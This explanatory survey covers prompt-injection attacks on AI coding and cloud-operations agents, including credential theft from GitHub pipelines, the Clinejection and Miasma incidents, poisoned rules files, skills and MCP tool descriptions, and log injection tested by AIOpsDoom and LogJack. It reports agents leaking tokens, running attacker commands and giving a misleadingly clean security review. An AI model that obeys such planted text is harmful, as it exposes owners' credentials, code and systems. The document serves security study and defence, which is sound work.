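Two of the attacks stole credentials that the workflow left within the agent's reach. By default, GitHub's checkout step writes the GITHUB_TOKEN into a settings file in the project folder, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. An agent that can read the folder can read the token and quote it in its review. In OpenAI's workflow, instructions in a pull request's description made GPT-4o mini do this. GPT-5 refused the instructions in the description but followed them when they were in AGENTS.md. Google's agent doesn't pass its API key to the programs it starts, but the attack recovered the key from the process that started them.

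Another attack targeted the agent's judgement. The pull request added a security module that checked a secret token with an ordinary comparison. Such a comparison can stop at the first wrong character, so an attacker who times the responses can work out the token piece by piece. Claude normally pointed out this flaw. The attackers then wrote in a new CLAUDE.md file that another team reviewed comparison operators in security code and that the reviewer should leave them alone. In its next review, Claude said the token comparison was handled appropriately and raised only points unrelated to security. The agent ran no suspicious command and leaked no secret, so a monitor that looks for dangerous actions would have missed the attack.

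The last two attacks needed only ordinary text. Cline's workflow responded to anyone's comment that mentioned the agent. An issue presented as a routine diagnostic request made the agent, running on GPT-4o mini, list the owner's private repositories in a public reply. The cost attack used a pull request of the maximum length that asked for an equally long response. It worked on all four providers' agents but cost the owner only $1.11 per pull request, or $0.32 if the model refused. A hundred would cost at most $111, which is minor compared with a stolen credential.

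### Why simulated tests missed most of these attacks

Researchers usually test agents with simulated tools, which are cheaper and safer than live systems. Isbarov and colleagues adapted ten pipeline tasks to three such simulators and compared the simulators' predictions with live results for 69 combinations of task, model and user request. In live runs, 14 of the 69 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo, which tests agents in mock applications, missed ten of those 14. The other two simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, missed all 14.

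The simulator recorded the token theft as a failed attack even when the model followed the planted instruction and requested the contents of the settings file. The mock shell returned nothing because no checkout had run and no token existed. On a real runner, the same request returned a working credential.

AgentDojo also wrongly predicted that eight attacks would succeed on GitHub. Those attacks tried either to read a token that the real sandbox hides from the agent's commands or to send data to an outside server that the real network rules block.

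InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live results 79.7% of the time, slightly more than AgentDojo at 73.9%, but only because they predicted that every attack would fail and most did. The miss rates are therefore a better measure of the simulators than overall agreement, although they are weak evidence of how the simulators perform elsewhere. None of the three was designed for build pipelines, and six of the ten tasks depended on files or settings that exist only on a real runner, so the simulators were bound to do badly on those tasks.

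Live testing also ruled out an attack that looked serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had suggested hiding instructions in a test's error message, which another workflow would pass to an agent that repairs failed builds. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account, and the agent moved a release label to unreviewed code. But the workflow never ran when the attack came from an outsider's fork, because GitHub leaves out information that the workflow checks before starting. A simulator without this rule would have reported a severe vulnerability that no outsider could use.

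### Comment and Control

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan published *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, which describes attacks on agents from three companies. The title plays on "command and control", the outside server that usually directs malware and collects what it steals. In these attacks, the attacker used GitHub instead, writing instructions in an issue or pull request and collecting the credentials from the agent's reply.

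Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review pasted a pull request's title into the prompt and placed no limits on Claude's tools. Guan used the title to make Claude list the running programs and their environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. Here, those settings included the keys. Claude reported the keys as a security finding, and the workflow posted them in a comment. The output also went to the workflow's log, where an attacker could collect it with less chance of anyone noticing.

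An issue followed by increasingly forceful comments led Google's Gemini CLI Action to post its own API key publicly. Google paid a $1,337 bounty.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. It works on an issue only after someone assigns the issue to it, so Guan hid the instructions in an HTML comment, which the web page doesn't show but the agent reads. The person who assigned the issue saw only an innocent request for help with debugging. GitHub had also built three protections around the agent, and Guan got past each of them:

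- A filter removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell. The agent's other processes kept theirs, and the shell could read them.
- A scanner searched each change for text that looked like a token. Encoding the stolen data changed its appearance.
- A firewall blocked most outside addresses. It had to allow GitHub itself, so the agent delivered the data by committing it to a pull request.

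Guan demonstrated these attacks but does not report any thefts from other people's projects. Anthropic rated the flaw's severity 9.4 out of 10 and blocked the command that lists running programs, but Guan points out that another common command reveals the same information. Anthropic also added security advice to its documentation, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". GitHub first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500. It called the exposure an architectural limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict it.

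Lyons (2026) reports in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the companies had published an advisory or assigned the flaws the identifiers that security teams use to track them. Guan told her that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users would not receive a change made in a later version, and without an advisory they might not know they needed it.

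### Clinejection

Another attack, on Cline itself, ended with an unauthorised release of the company's software. In December 2025, Cline added a workflow to its GitHub repository that used Claude to sort new issues. Anyone could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

In February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed in *Clinejection* that an issue's title was enough to take control. In his test title, which looked like an error message, he told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's installation script could run any command the attacker chose, and Claude could not inspect it first. In a copy of the repository, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the package in every attempt.

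The same model had been the most resistant in the Gray Swan competition. The results probably differ because participants in the competition had to make the model take a harmful action, while Khan only had to get it to install a package that contained the harm, and installing packages is a routine step in software work. When Isbarov and colleagues used an issue to ask Claude models directly for a token, every attempt failed. Khan's result supports Willison's doubt that automated checks can catch a malicious package.

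After the prompt injection, the attack relied on ordinary weaknesses in the pipeline. The issue workflow could not change Cline's code, and it directly exposed only one secret, the key for Claude. The tokens for publishing Cline belonged to a separate nightly workflow, but the two workflows shared a cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps for later runs to reuse.

A workflow cannot overwrite a cache entry, but since November 2025 GitHub has deleted the oldest entries as soon as the total exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine files, then save altered files under the same names. The nightly workflow would load them and run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens. The attacker could use those tokens to release the main version of Cline as well as the nightly one.

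Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, followed it up several times and published his findings on 9 February after getting no useful reply. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's account of what happened next. The company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the token Cline had left active to publish a version of its command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on users' machines.

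The release stayed available for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The Hacker News (2026) quotes a researcher at Endor Labs who considered the overall impact low because the Cline program itself was unchanged and OpenClaw is legitimate software. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

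It is less certain whether the attacker stole that token through prompt injection. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, but could not tell whether they had entered through the issue workflow. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* likewise describes the method of theft as unconfirmed. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before he published his findings and then used the injection. That is the most likely explanation, because the issue workflow was the easiest way in.

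Cline has since removed the AI workflows and stopped using the cache in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a particular workflow run. Any future agent of this kind will have read-only access and no shell. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

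### A penetration test on an issue-fixing assistant

Cline's workflow started without anyone's approval, but having a person start the process does not necessarily help. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM team's 2025 test of a proprietary assistant for fixing GitHub issues. The assistant, which ran on unnamed open models, started when a developer added a special label to an issue. It then looked for the cause of the bug and, if the settings allowed, proposed a code change.

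The assistant's developers argued that adding the label meant consenting to everything the agent did afterwards. Like Guan, the testers hid instructions from the person adding the label. They put them in a link with no visible text, which GitHub displays as blank space, but the assistant received the full source of the issue.

The assistant also tended to accept an issue's claims even when the code contradicted them. An outsider could invent an error report and tell the assistant to edit its working copy of the project until it matched the report. This did not change the real repository, but the assistant based its proposed fix on the altered copy. When an attempt failed, the assistant explained its reasoning in a comment, so an attacker could use these comments to refine the attack on their own repository before trying it on the real target.

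The developers had tried to secure the assistant's shell by listing permitted commands and forbidden options. The testers found that some of the permitted commands had little-known features for running other programs. In one of them, a search tool, the developers had blocked the best-known option for running a program but overlooked another that did the same thing.

From there, an attacker could use a malicious issue to open a connection from the assistant's server to their own. The server could also reach cloud storage that held copies of other repositories using the assistant, so an issue filed on one project could expose the code of unrelated projects. The testers worked faster because they had access to the assistant's source code, though Eykholt and colleagues say a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

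### Countermeasures and what they cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several defences against their nine pull-request attacks. They also ran five legitimate review tasks to see how much each defence interfered with normal reviews.

| Defence | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't store the checkout token | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
| Restrict the agent's tools, including the shell | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
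| Delete Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Token, tool and Markdown measures together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Those three, and trusted authors only | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

The first defence takes one line in the workflow file and had no downside in these tests, so there is little reason not to use it. However, it protects only one credential. It would not have protected the keys in Comment and Control, which the agent read from running processes, or Cline's publishing tokens, which belonged to another workflow.

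Restricting the agent's tools stopped every theft of credentials in the nine attacks, but it also blocked one legitimate task that needed the shell. Removing the shell would have blocked the installation that began Clinejection. Restricting tools didn't prevent the review that overlooked a security flaw, because that attack used no tools. Preventing the agent from merging code didn't prevent it either. A person then decides whether to merge, but still receives a misleading review.

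Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, because they all came from strangers. But it also denies outsiders the service, and reviewing their work may be why the project installed the agent. Requiring a maintainer to approve each run stops an attack only if the maintainer refuses the run, which again denies the outsider the service. An approved run is as exposed as before, and a maintainer could approve an attack without noticing it if the text is hidden, as it was in the Copilot and IBM attacks.

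For projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend combining the token, tool and Markdown measures. Two attacks still worked against this combination, the cost attack and a pull request description that persuaded the agent not to report a flaw. The task counts are too small to show reliably how much these measures reduce the agent's usefulness, because a drop from five tasks to four or three is a difference of only one or two tasks.

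Deleting Markdown files removes CLAUDE.md and its equivalents, but it also removes legitimate documentation and leaves other file types in place. Google's agent can load custom commands from files in another format, and Anthropic's workflow accepts tools written in Python or TypeScript. The researchers tested attacks only through Markdown files.

Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports a demonstration by the firm Adversa AI that used another kind of configuration file. A pull request included a file defining a helper program for Claude Code. When the pipeline ran, Claude Code started the program, which sent the runner's environment variables to an outside address. On a developer's own machine, a dialog would first have asked whether to trust the project, but a pipeline has nobody to answer it. The program ran before the model had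 read anything, so the attack would have worked even if the model refused every injected instruction.

A more complete defence would prevent an unmerged branch from supplying any file that configures the agent. But the agent's maker decides which files those are and can add more with each new version, so a team that blocks them all today may miss one after the next update.

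## Coding assistants on a developer's machine

A coding assistant such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor usually runs on a developer's own computer, under the developer's account. It can read the developer's other projects, use keys stored on the computer and act through sessions that are already logged in. An agent in a pipeline, by contrast, runs on a temporary machine with the credentials that its workflow supplies. The developer's computer outlasts the task, so a program that an attacker installs today can still be collecting passwords next month.

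A person is supposed to supervise the assistant. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the assistant's permission requests. Even a careful user may not get a request to refuse. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a flaw that let injected text make the assistant send API keys to an outside server without asking. Anthropic fixed it in June 2025.

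Attackers mainly reach coding assistants through project rules files, set-up steps, skills and tool servers. In each case the developer brings the attacker's material onto the machine, usually to save time.

### Project rules files

Cursor and GitHub Copilot read files of standing instructions, much as Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md. Developers clone projects that already contain these files and copy others from public collections, so an attacker can get one onto a developer's machine without a pull request.

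Liu, Zhao and colleagues (*Your AI, My Shell*, 2025) built AIShellJack, a system for testing what a malicious rules file could do. They took 314 harmful tasks from a public library for testing security software, covering 70 techniques that intruders use. They removed giveaway words such as "exfiltration", presented each task as a mandatory first step for debugging, and added it to a popular rules file. A script then opened a project in the editor, asked the assistant to restructure the code according to the rules, and logged the commands the assistant ran.

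When Cursor chose its own model, the attacks succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time across five projects. In a comparison of editors and models on one of those projects, attacks succeeded most often against Cursor choosing its own model (83.4%) and least often against GitHub Copilot running Gemini 2.5 Pro (41.1%). Later accounts sometimes misreport these figures. The survey *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) gives 84% as the success rate for data theft, but the original study reported 55.6%, the lowest rate of any category.

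The tests used mid-2025 versions of both editors in their most permissive settings, which let them run any command without approval. The researchers ran each test once and counted an attack as successful even if the assistant carried out only part of it, although about 90% of the successes they checked by hand were complete.

The risk would have remained even if commands had required approval. In another test, the rules file contained an instruction to write the harmful command into the project's main program, where it would run the next time the developer started the program. The command ended up in the program in 277 of 314 runs.

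The attacker's wording mattered far more than the developer's. However the developer phrased the request, 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded. When the researchers removed the "mandatory first step" heading and kept only the debugging excuse, no attacks succeeded. That suggests model makers could train models to resist this trick, and newer models may have learned to. In the pipeline tests by Isbarov and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both attacks that came through configuration files.

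Attackers can also search for subtler wording. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly varies an injected rule to find versions that lead the assistant to a package the attacker chose. The paper reports high success rates, and the detectors tested did not reliably identify the poisoned files. A rule about which package to use also looks more ordinary than one telling the assistant to search the machine for passwords.

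### Set-up steps and dependencies

A newly cloned project rarely works until someone installs the packages it depends on and runs a set-up command. Many developers now leave this chore to an assistant. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, describe a demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, in which a user asked Claude Code only to get a project running:

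1. Claude Code read the set-up notes and installed the listed packages.
2. It tried to use the program, which stopped with an error message naming the command that would initialise it.
3. It ran that command, which started a script in the repository.
4. The script looked up a text record in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and ran the contents as a command.
5. The command gave the attacker an interactive session on the machine, with all the developer's permissions.

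Nothing in the repository looked malicious, because each piece was ordinary. Many programs need initialising, helpful error messages include the fix, and set-up scripts often download settings. The harmful command was only in the attacker's DNS record, so a scan of the repository could not find it, and the attacker could change it without editing the code.

Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they write that the repository contained no malicious code. The script ran whatever text it received from the internet, and a reviewer who understood that line would have had good reason to stop. They also don't report the model version or the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often.

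A developer who followed the same notes by hand would have run the same command, but might have opened the script first. The assistant removes that opportunity. Hall and Engelbrecht want assistants to show the user what a set-up command will run, including anything its scripts download.

#### How often assistants run a poisoned project

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often assistants run harmful code already in a project. They took 20 real repositories and added code that sends a planted secret to a test server. The attack didn't depend on any text addressed to the assistant. Codex, running on GPT-5.4 with permission to take any action without asking, then did four kinds of task, about 480 times each.

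| Task | Runs in which the secret reached the server |
|---|---|
| Run the project's tests | 45.5% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

The assistant's suspicion of a file seems to depend on the user's request. It warned the user 35.7% of the time when it read the poisoned file during installation, but only 11.3% of the time when it read the file to run tests. Zhu and colleagues think the assistant treats installation files as something to inspect and test files as something to execute. The lower rates for features and bugs probably have less to do with caution, since those tasks often don't involve running the poisoned file at all.

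Adding security rules to the assistant's instructions produced more warnings but did not reliably reduce thefts, often because the warning came after the code had run. GPT-5.5 in Codex was about as vulnerable as GPT-5.4, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant of the four combinations tested. Training a model to ignore strangers' instructions does little against this kind of attack, because the attack contains no such instructions.

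#### Claude Code and Codex in their automatic modes

Injected text has become much less effective against the newest models, at least in the test that Trajectory Labs ran for Anthropic in July 2026. Every attack failed against three Claude models in auto mode, which includes automated checks. Anthropic also reported that with the checks switched off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts. The models therefore account for nearly all the resistance, and the test provides almost no evidence about what the checks add.

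The checks made a bigger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time without them and 5.83% with them. OpenAI has since updated its automatic reviewer, so the second figure may be out of date. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, so no model in the comparison faced an attacker who had adapted to it.

An attacker who adapts can still succeed. In August 2026 the researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) treats it as a challenge to Anthropic's confidence. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that three versions of the attack worked in three, three and four out of five runs. Those samples are too small to give a rate, but they show that zero successes in 720 attempts is not a guarantee. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*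 describes another attack on the automatic modes of Claude Code and Codex, which spreads injected text through the source code of a library that the user wants checked for security flaws.

### Skills

A skill is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that prepares an assistant for a particular job, such as processing spreadsheets. Its main file, SKILL.md, opens with metadata that identifies the skill. As *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) explains, the metadata of every installed skill goes into the system prompt before the user asks for anything, even if the assistant never uses the skill. A stranger whose skill is installed can therefore put text in the system prompt, which models are trained to give the most authority.

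Skills are also hard to secure because they are supposed to contain instructions. An assistant can treat a bug report purely as information and still do its job, but a skill is useless if the assistant doesn't follow it.

The benchmark *Skill-Inject* (2026) tests whether assistants can tell a skill's legitimate instructions from planted ones. It has 23 skills and 71 injections, including 30 that no assistant should follow and 41 that might be acceptable in some settings. Pairing these with real tasks gives 202 tests. *SkillSecurer* (2026) summarises the results as attack success rates of 7–17% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 57–83% against Gemini models.

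Only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in the Gray Swan competition. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but one would expect a much higher rate when the planted text is in a file that the assistant has been told to obey.

Attackers can automate the creation of malicious skills. In *SkillJect* (2026), one model rewrites SKILL.md, a second uses the skill, and a third examines what happened and suggests improvements. The harmful code stays in a helper script, and SKILL.md only presents the script as a required first step, a framing that worked in AIShellJack. Scanning skills before installation can help, but its effectiveness depends on the scanner. On one set of 3,944 malicious skills that *SkillSecurer* describes, scanners that look for fixed patterns caught 21–35% of the prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while detectors built on language models caught up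 to 98%.

### Tool servers and their descriptions

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting tools to assistants, an MCP server is the program that provides the tools. It gives the assistant's software each tool's name, a description of what it does and the arguments it accepts. The software puts these into the prompt because the model needs them to call the tool.

A malicious supplier can put instructions for the model in a tool's description. For instance, the description of a harmless-looking calculator could contain an instruction to include a private file in the model's request. The model reads this description along with the others before it calls any tool, so the instruction can influence the session even if nobody uses the calculator.

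There is less evidence of attackers doing this in practice. *SANDWORM_MODE npm worm*, a secondary account on ai-era.pages.dev, describes a February 2026 attack through npm packages that hid instructions in tool-server descriptions. It presents the method as one criminals already use.

#### One token for public and private repositories

A server with honest tool descriptions can still be unsafe, because its tools may return text written by a stranger. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's own MCP server and Claude 4 Opus. An attacker planted instructions in an issue on a user's public repository. When the user asked Claude to look through the open issues, Claude read the instructions, fetched information from the user's private repositories and put it in a pull request on the public one. The leaked details included the user's salary and plans to move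 abroad.

The GitHub MCP server worked as designed. It acts with the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, and Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* traces the exposure to a single GitHub token that covers both public and private repositories. GitHub confirmed that the token could read the private repositories, but nothing checked whether a stranger's issue should be able to trigger that access.

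Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow every call. It recommends giving the assistant access only to the repositories it needs, or limiting each session to one repository. Either rule would have stopped the theft in the demonstration, but would also prevent legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a private service after a change to a public library. Invariant sells software that enforces such rules, though a token with access to fewer repositories provides much of the same protection.

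### Attacks in real repositories

Almost everything above comes from researchers' demonstrations. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched GitHub for real cases, looking for text that the website hides from people but an assistant receives. Among the READMEs (introductory pages) of the two million most popular repositories, 107 contained hidden text for AI systems, and only four of those were attacks. One was an instruction for any coding agent to run a long download and training job without asking the user to confirm. In 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, the researchers found 43 attacks. When they replayed these on five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

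Hidden text is more often legitimate than malicious. Two-thirds of the 2,281 hidden messages in issues, pull requests and comments came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance to record which agent had claimed a job. These notes are easy to forge, because anyone who can comment can type an identical one. Forty-seven of the notes, across ten projects, recorded that something was approved or ready to merge, or that a check had been bypassed. The researchers found no attacker copying a project's real notes, but they did not test whether the agents check who wrote them.

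These counts are a minimum because the search covered only hidden text. It left out visible rules, skills and scripts like the one in the 0DIN demonstration, and would also have missed the year's largest known attack on users of coding assistants.

#### The Miasma worm

Miasma is a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. It steals credentials for cloud services, npm and GitHub, and uses the stolen tokens to infect more projects. On 3 June 2026, as SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* documents, one branch of the campaign pushed the worm straight into GitHub repositories, along with five ways of starting it:

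| Tool | What started the worm |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that the program runs at the start of a session |
| Gemini CLI | The same kind of command |
| VS Code | A task that runs when someone opens the folder |
| npm | The project's test command, which the attacker had replaced |
| Cursor | A rule instructing the assistant to run the worm as part of project set-up |

Only the Cursor rule was a prompt injection. The other four were ordinary automation that would have run the worm regardless of how the model responded. SafeDep does not report whether any Cursor assistant followed the rule.

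The worm appears to have spread between repositories using stolen tokens. It changed five of one maintainer's repositories directly within 49 seconds, without needing an assistant. SafeDep found the same start-up files in 123 repositories and considers that a minimum. SafeDep could not confirm how the attacker first gained access to the maintainer's account. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces the wider campaign to a developer's credential that had been circulating among criminals for seven weeks.

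Hyrax's *Miasma* (2026) gives assistants a larger role. It reports that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories on 5 June, and says the worm got in when a developer opened a trusted project in an editor with an AI agent. That is possible, since the worm steals tokens from machines where it runs. But SafeDep closely examined only one Microsoft repository, and established that the attacker had a contributor's stolen token but not how they got it. The best-supported reading is that the worm used instructions to an assistant as one way to reach new machines, but no infection by that route has been confirmed.

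Miasma also spread without using coding assistants. In a later wave on 24 June, according to ThaiCERT's *Miasma Malware Campaign Found Hiding Malicious Code* (2026), the attackers took over an npm maintainer's account and published more than 20 infected package versions in under three seconds. SafeDep advises developers to delete any infected copy of the 3 June repositories without opening it in an editor. It also warns that most code reviews ignore the configuration folders where the attacker put four of the five triggers.

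## Cloud logs, cloud credentials and destructive commands

A stranger can get text into the team assistant's prompt by sending the team's service a request that fails, without touching the repository or any package it installs. Error logs often include the input that triggered the error, so when the assistant reads the log to repair the service, it reads the stranger's text along with the service's own messages.

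### From a failed request to a harmful repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, automated this attack with a tool called AIOpsDoom. (AIOps is the industry's name for using AI to run computer systems.) The attacker needs no special access to the service and no knowledge of the assistant:

1. The tool lists the pages and functions that the service offers to the public.
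2. It sends them faulty requests, such as one to follow a user who doesn't exist, and puts the attacker's text in every field it can safely change.
3. The service logs the errors, including the attacker's text.
4. The flood of errors sets off an alert, which starts the assistant.
5. The assistant reads the logs, finds what looks like an explanation and a fix, and recommends the fix or carries it out.

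The text offers a false cause for the errors and a harmful remedy, which is exactly the kind of information an assistant investigating errors is looking for. It doesn't tell the assistant to abandon its task. For example, it might attribute the errors to an outdated web server and recommend an update from a package source the attacker controls.

Pasquini and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both now old models, in three mock services. The agents proposed the attacker's fix in about 90% of 180 trials (96% with GPT-4o and 84% with GPT-4.1). Each such proposal counted as a success, whether or not the agent carried it out. Ten standard injections all failed, even in the easiest configuration to attack, and the agent often identified them as malicious.

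A person reviewing the proposed fix may not catch the problem. In one run, the agent added the web server's exact version number, which the attacker had not supplied, to the attacker's false diagnosis. Because that detail was true, it made the diagnosis more convincing.

At least one commercial product had the same weakness. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, from the security firm Tenable, describes an attack on Google's assistant for cloud customers. Tenable reported the attack in December 2024. The researchers put instructions in a request's User-Agent header, which normally identifies the browser, and Google's cloud logged the request. When a user asked Gemini to explain the log entry, its summary included a phishing link. The user could see the injected text only by expanding the prompt's details.

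The attacker didn't need to log in. According to Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), the assistant could also query an inventory of the customer's cloud resources, so an attacker might have been able to make it put sensitive details into a link. Tenable describes this scenario but does not report trying it. By March 2025 Google had stopped showing clickable links in log summaries. That makes phishing harder, but the attacker's text still reaches the model.

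### What LogJack tested

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) examined assistants that can both read logs and issue cloud commands. Shah, who works at Amazon but did this research independently, wrote 42 log samples by hand to imitate application logs, error reports, build output and records of account activity. The samples were stored in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Of these, 32 contained an attack and 10 were harmless controls. The attacks tried to widen permissions, steal data, change settings, create resources or run the attacker's code.

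On 9 and 10 April 2026, Shah gave eight models tools to read this content and issue AWS and shell commands. The harness intercepted the commands without running them. Shah tested each model under three system prompts. The first said that it could investigate and fix problems, the second added that it must not carry out any fixes, and the third told it to carry out fixes directly. Each model went through 160 attack trials under each prompt, five for each attack, along with 50 control trials.

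Shah used two measures of success. A hijack means that the model's first dangerous command matched the injected one word for word. Influence means that the model issued any dangerous command, whatever its origin. These are the results under the first prompt:

| Model | Hijack, attack trials | Influence, attack trials | Any dangerous command, control trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
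| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Six of the eight models also issued commands that would have run the attacker's code. Llama and Gemini each did so in 29 of 30 trials, while neither Claude model ever did.

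As in the AIOpsDoom tests, routine-looking advice worked better than an obvious override. In five trials of each attack, GPT-4o always resisted one presented as a system override and always obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure. Devstral justified one such command by saying the logs documented the solution.

#### Hijack and influence

The hijack rate alone can make two models look more alike than they are. Kimi K2.5 and Opus 4.6 have similar rates, but Kimi issued dangerous commands in 42.5% of attack trials and no control trials. Opus issued them in 15.6% of attack trials (25 of 160) and 18% of control trials (9 of 50), so there is no sign that the attacks made it more likely to issue them.

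They did affect which commands Opus chose. In 14 trials it issued the attacker's exact command, which it could not have found in a harmless log. Both results give operators reason to worry, because an assistant that issues dangerous commands in response to ordinary logs can do damage without an attacker.

Sonnet 4.6 never repeated an injected command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 31 attack trials and in none of the controls. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, so the attacks probably affected the model despite its 0% hijack rate.

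The cause of the gap is less certain because the controls were separate logs rather than copies of the attack logs with the injected lines removed. A permissions failure in a log might lead a model to change permissions even without planted advice. Shah describes Sonnet's commands as investigation and repair steps that the model devised itself, under the influence of the injected text. Testing the same logs with and without the injected text would show how much that text contributed.

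A strict count of hijacks also leaves out partial successes. Gemini once identified part of a command as suspicious and removed an address meant to receive stolen data, but still issued the rest, which would have changed a production setting. Since Gemini rarely issued dangerous commands in the control trials, its 88.1% influence rate is probably a better measure of the danger than its 53.8% hijack rate.

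Shah's totals don't establish the paper's conclusion that spotting an attack doesn't prevent a model from acting dangerously. Sonnet detected injections in 115 trials and issued dangerous commands in 31, which adds up to 146 of 160 trials, so the two groups might not overlap. The same is true of Opus, with 128 detections and 25 trials with dangerous commands. Gemini's edited command is better evidence, though it is a single example.

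#### Telling the model not to act

When the system prompt told models not to carry out fixes, the hijack rate fell to 1.9% for Gemini, 0.6% for Opus and Qwen, and zero for four others. Llama still issued the injected command in 30% of trials. None of the eight models issued a dangerous command in the control trials under this prompt.

That is a large improvement for one added instruction, but it also stops the assistant from making repairs, so the engineer has to make them. A team that wants only a diagnosis can give the assistant a read-only role, which would have stopped Llama too.

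Telling models to carry out fixes directly had mixed effects on attacks that tried to run code. GPT-4o issued commands to run code in 28 of 30 trials, up from 22, while Llama's count fell from 29 to 19.

#### The cloud providers' filters

Shah also tested whether three filters would detect the attacks in the logs. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32, the one that announced a system override. Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI caught one but also flagged a harmless control.

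The AWS filter doesn't inspect tool results, so it never examined the logs. The paper's claim that log formatting defeated the filters of all three major cloud providers is therefore too strong in Amazon's case. The outcome is the same for customers, but the remedy is different, because AWS could extend its filter to tool results without making it better at recognising attacks.

According to Shah, the filters recognised the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log. Timestamps and error messages apparently made the attacks look routine. Google told Shah that its reward programme did not cover bypasses of its AI safety filters.

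#### How far the results reach

One person wrote all the attacks, labelled their difficulty and designed the rules for recognising a dangerous command. Nobody has validated those rules. Because the harness intercepted the commands, the test can't show which ones would have succeeded in a real account.

The confidence intervals are also too narrow. Shah treats the 160 trials as independent and puts Sonnet's true hijack rate at no more than 2.3%. But the trials came from only 32 attacks, each run five times, and a model may well respond to the same text the same way each time. If all five trials of each attack had the same result, the upper limit would be about 11%.

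LogJack also tested older models. Its two Claude models predate the ones that resisted every attack in the Trajectory Labs test, although that test covered coding and not cloud repairs.

### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated LogJack with newer models and a working cloud account, but two later studies cover parts of the question. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) put injected text into synthetic security logs and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, which had no tools. False claims to speak for the security team made the model label an attack as harmless 68% of the time, while plain orders to disregard earlier instructions never did.

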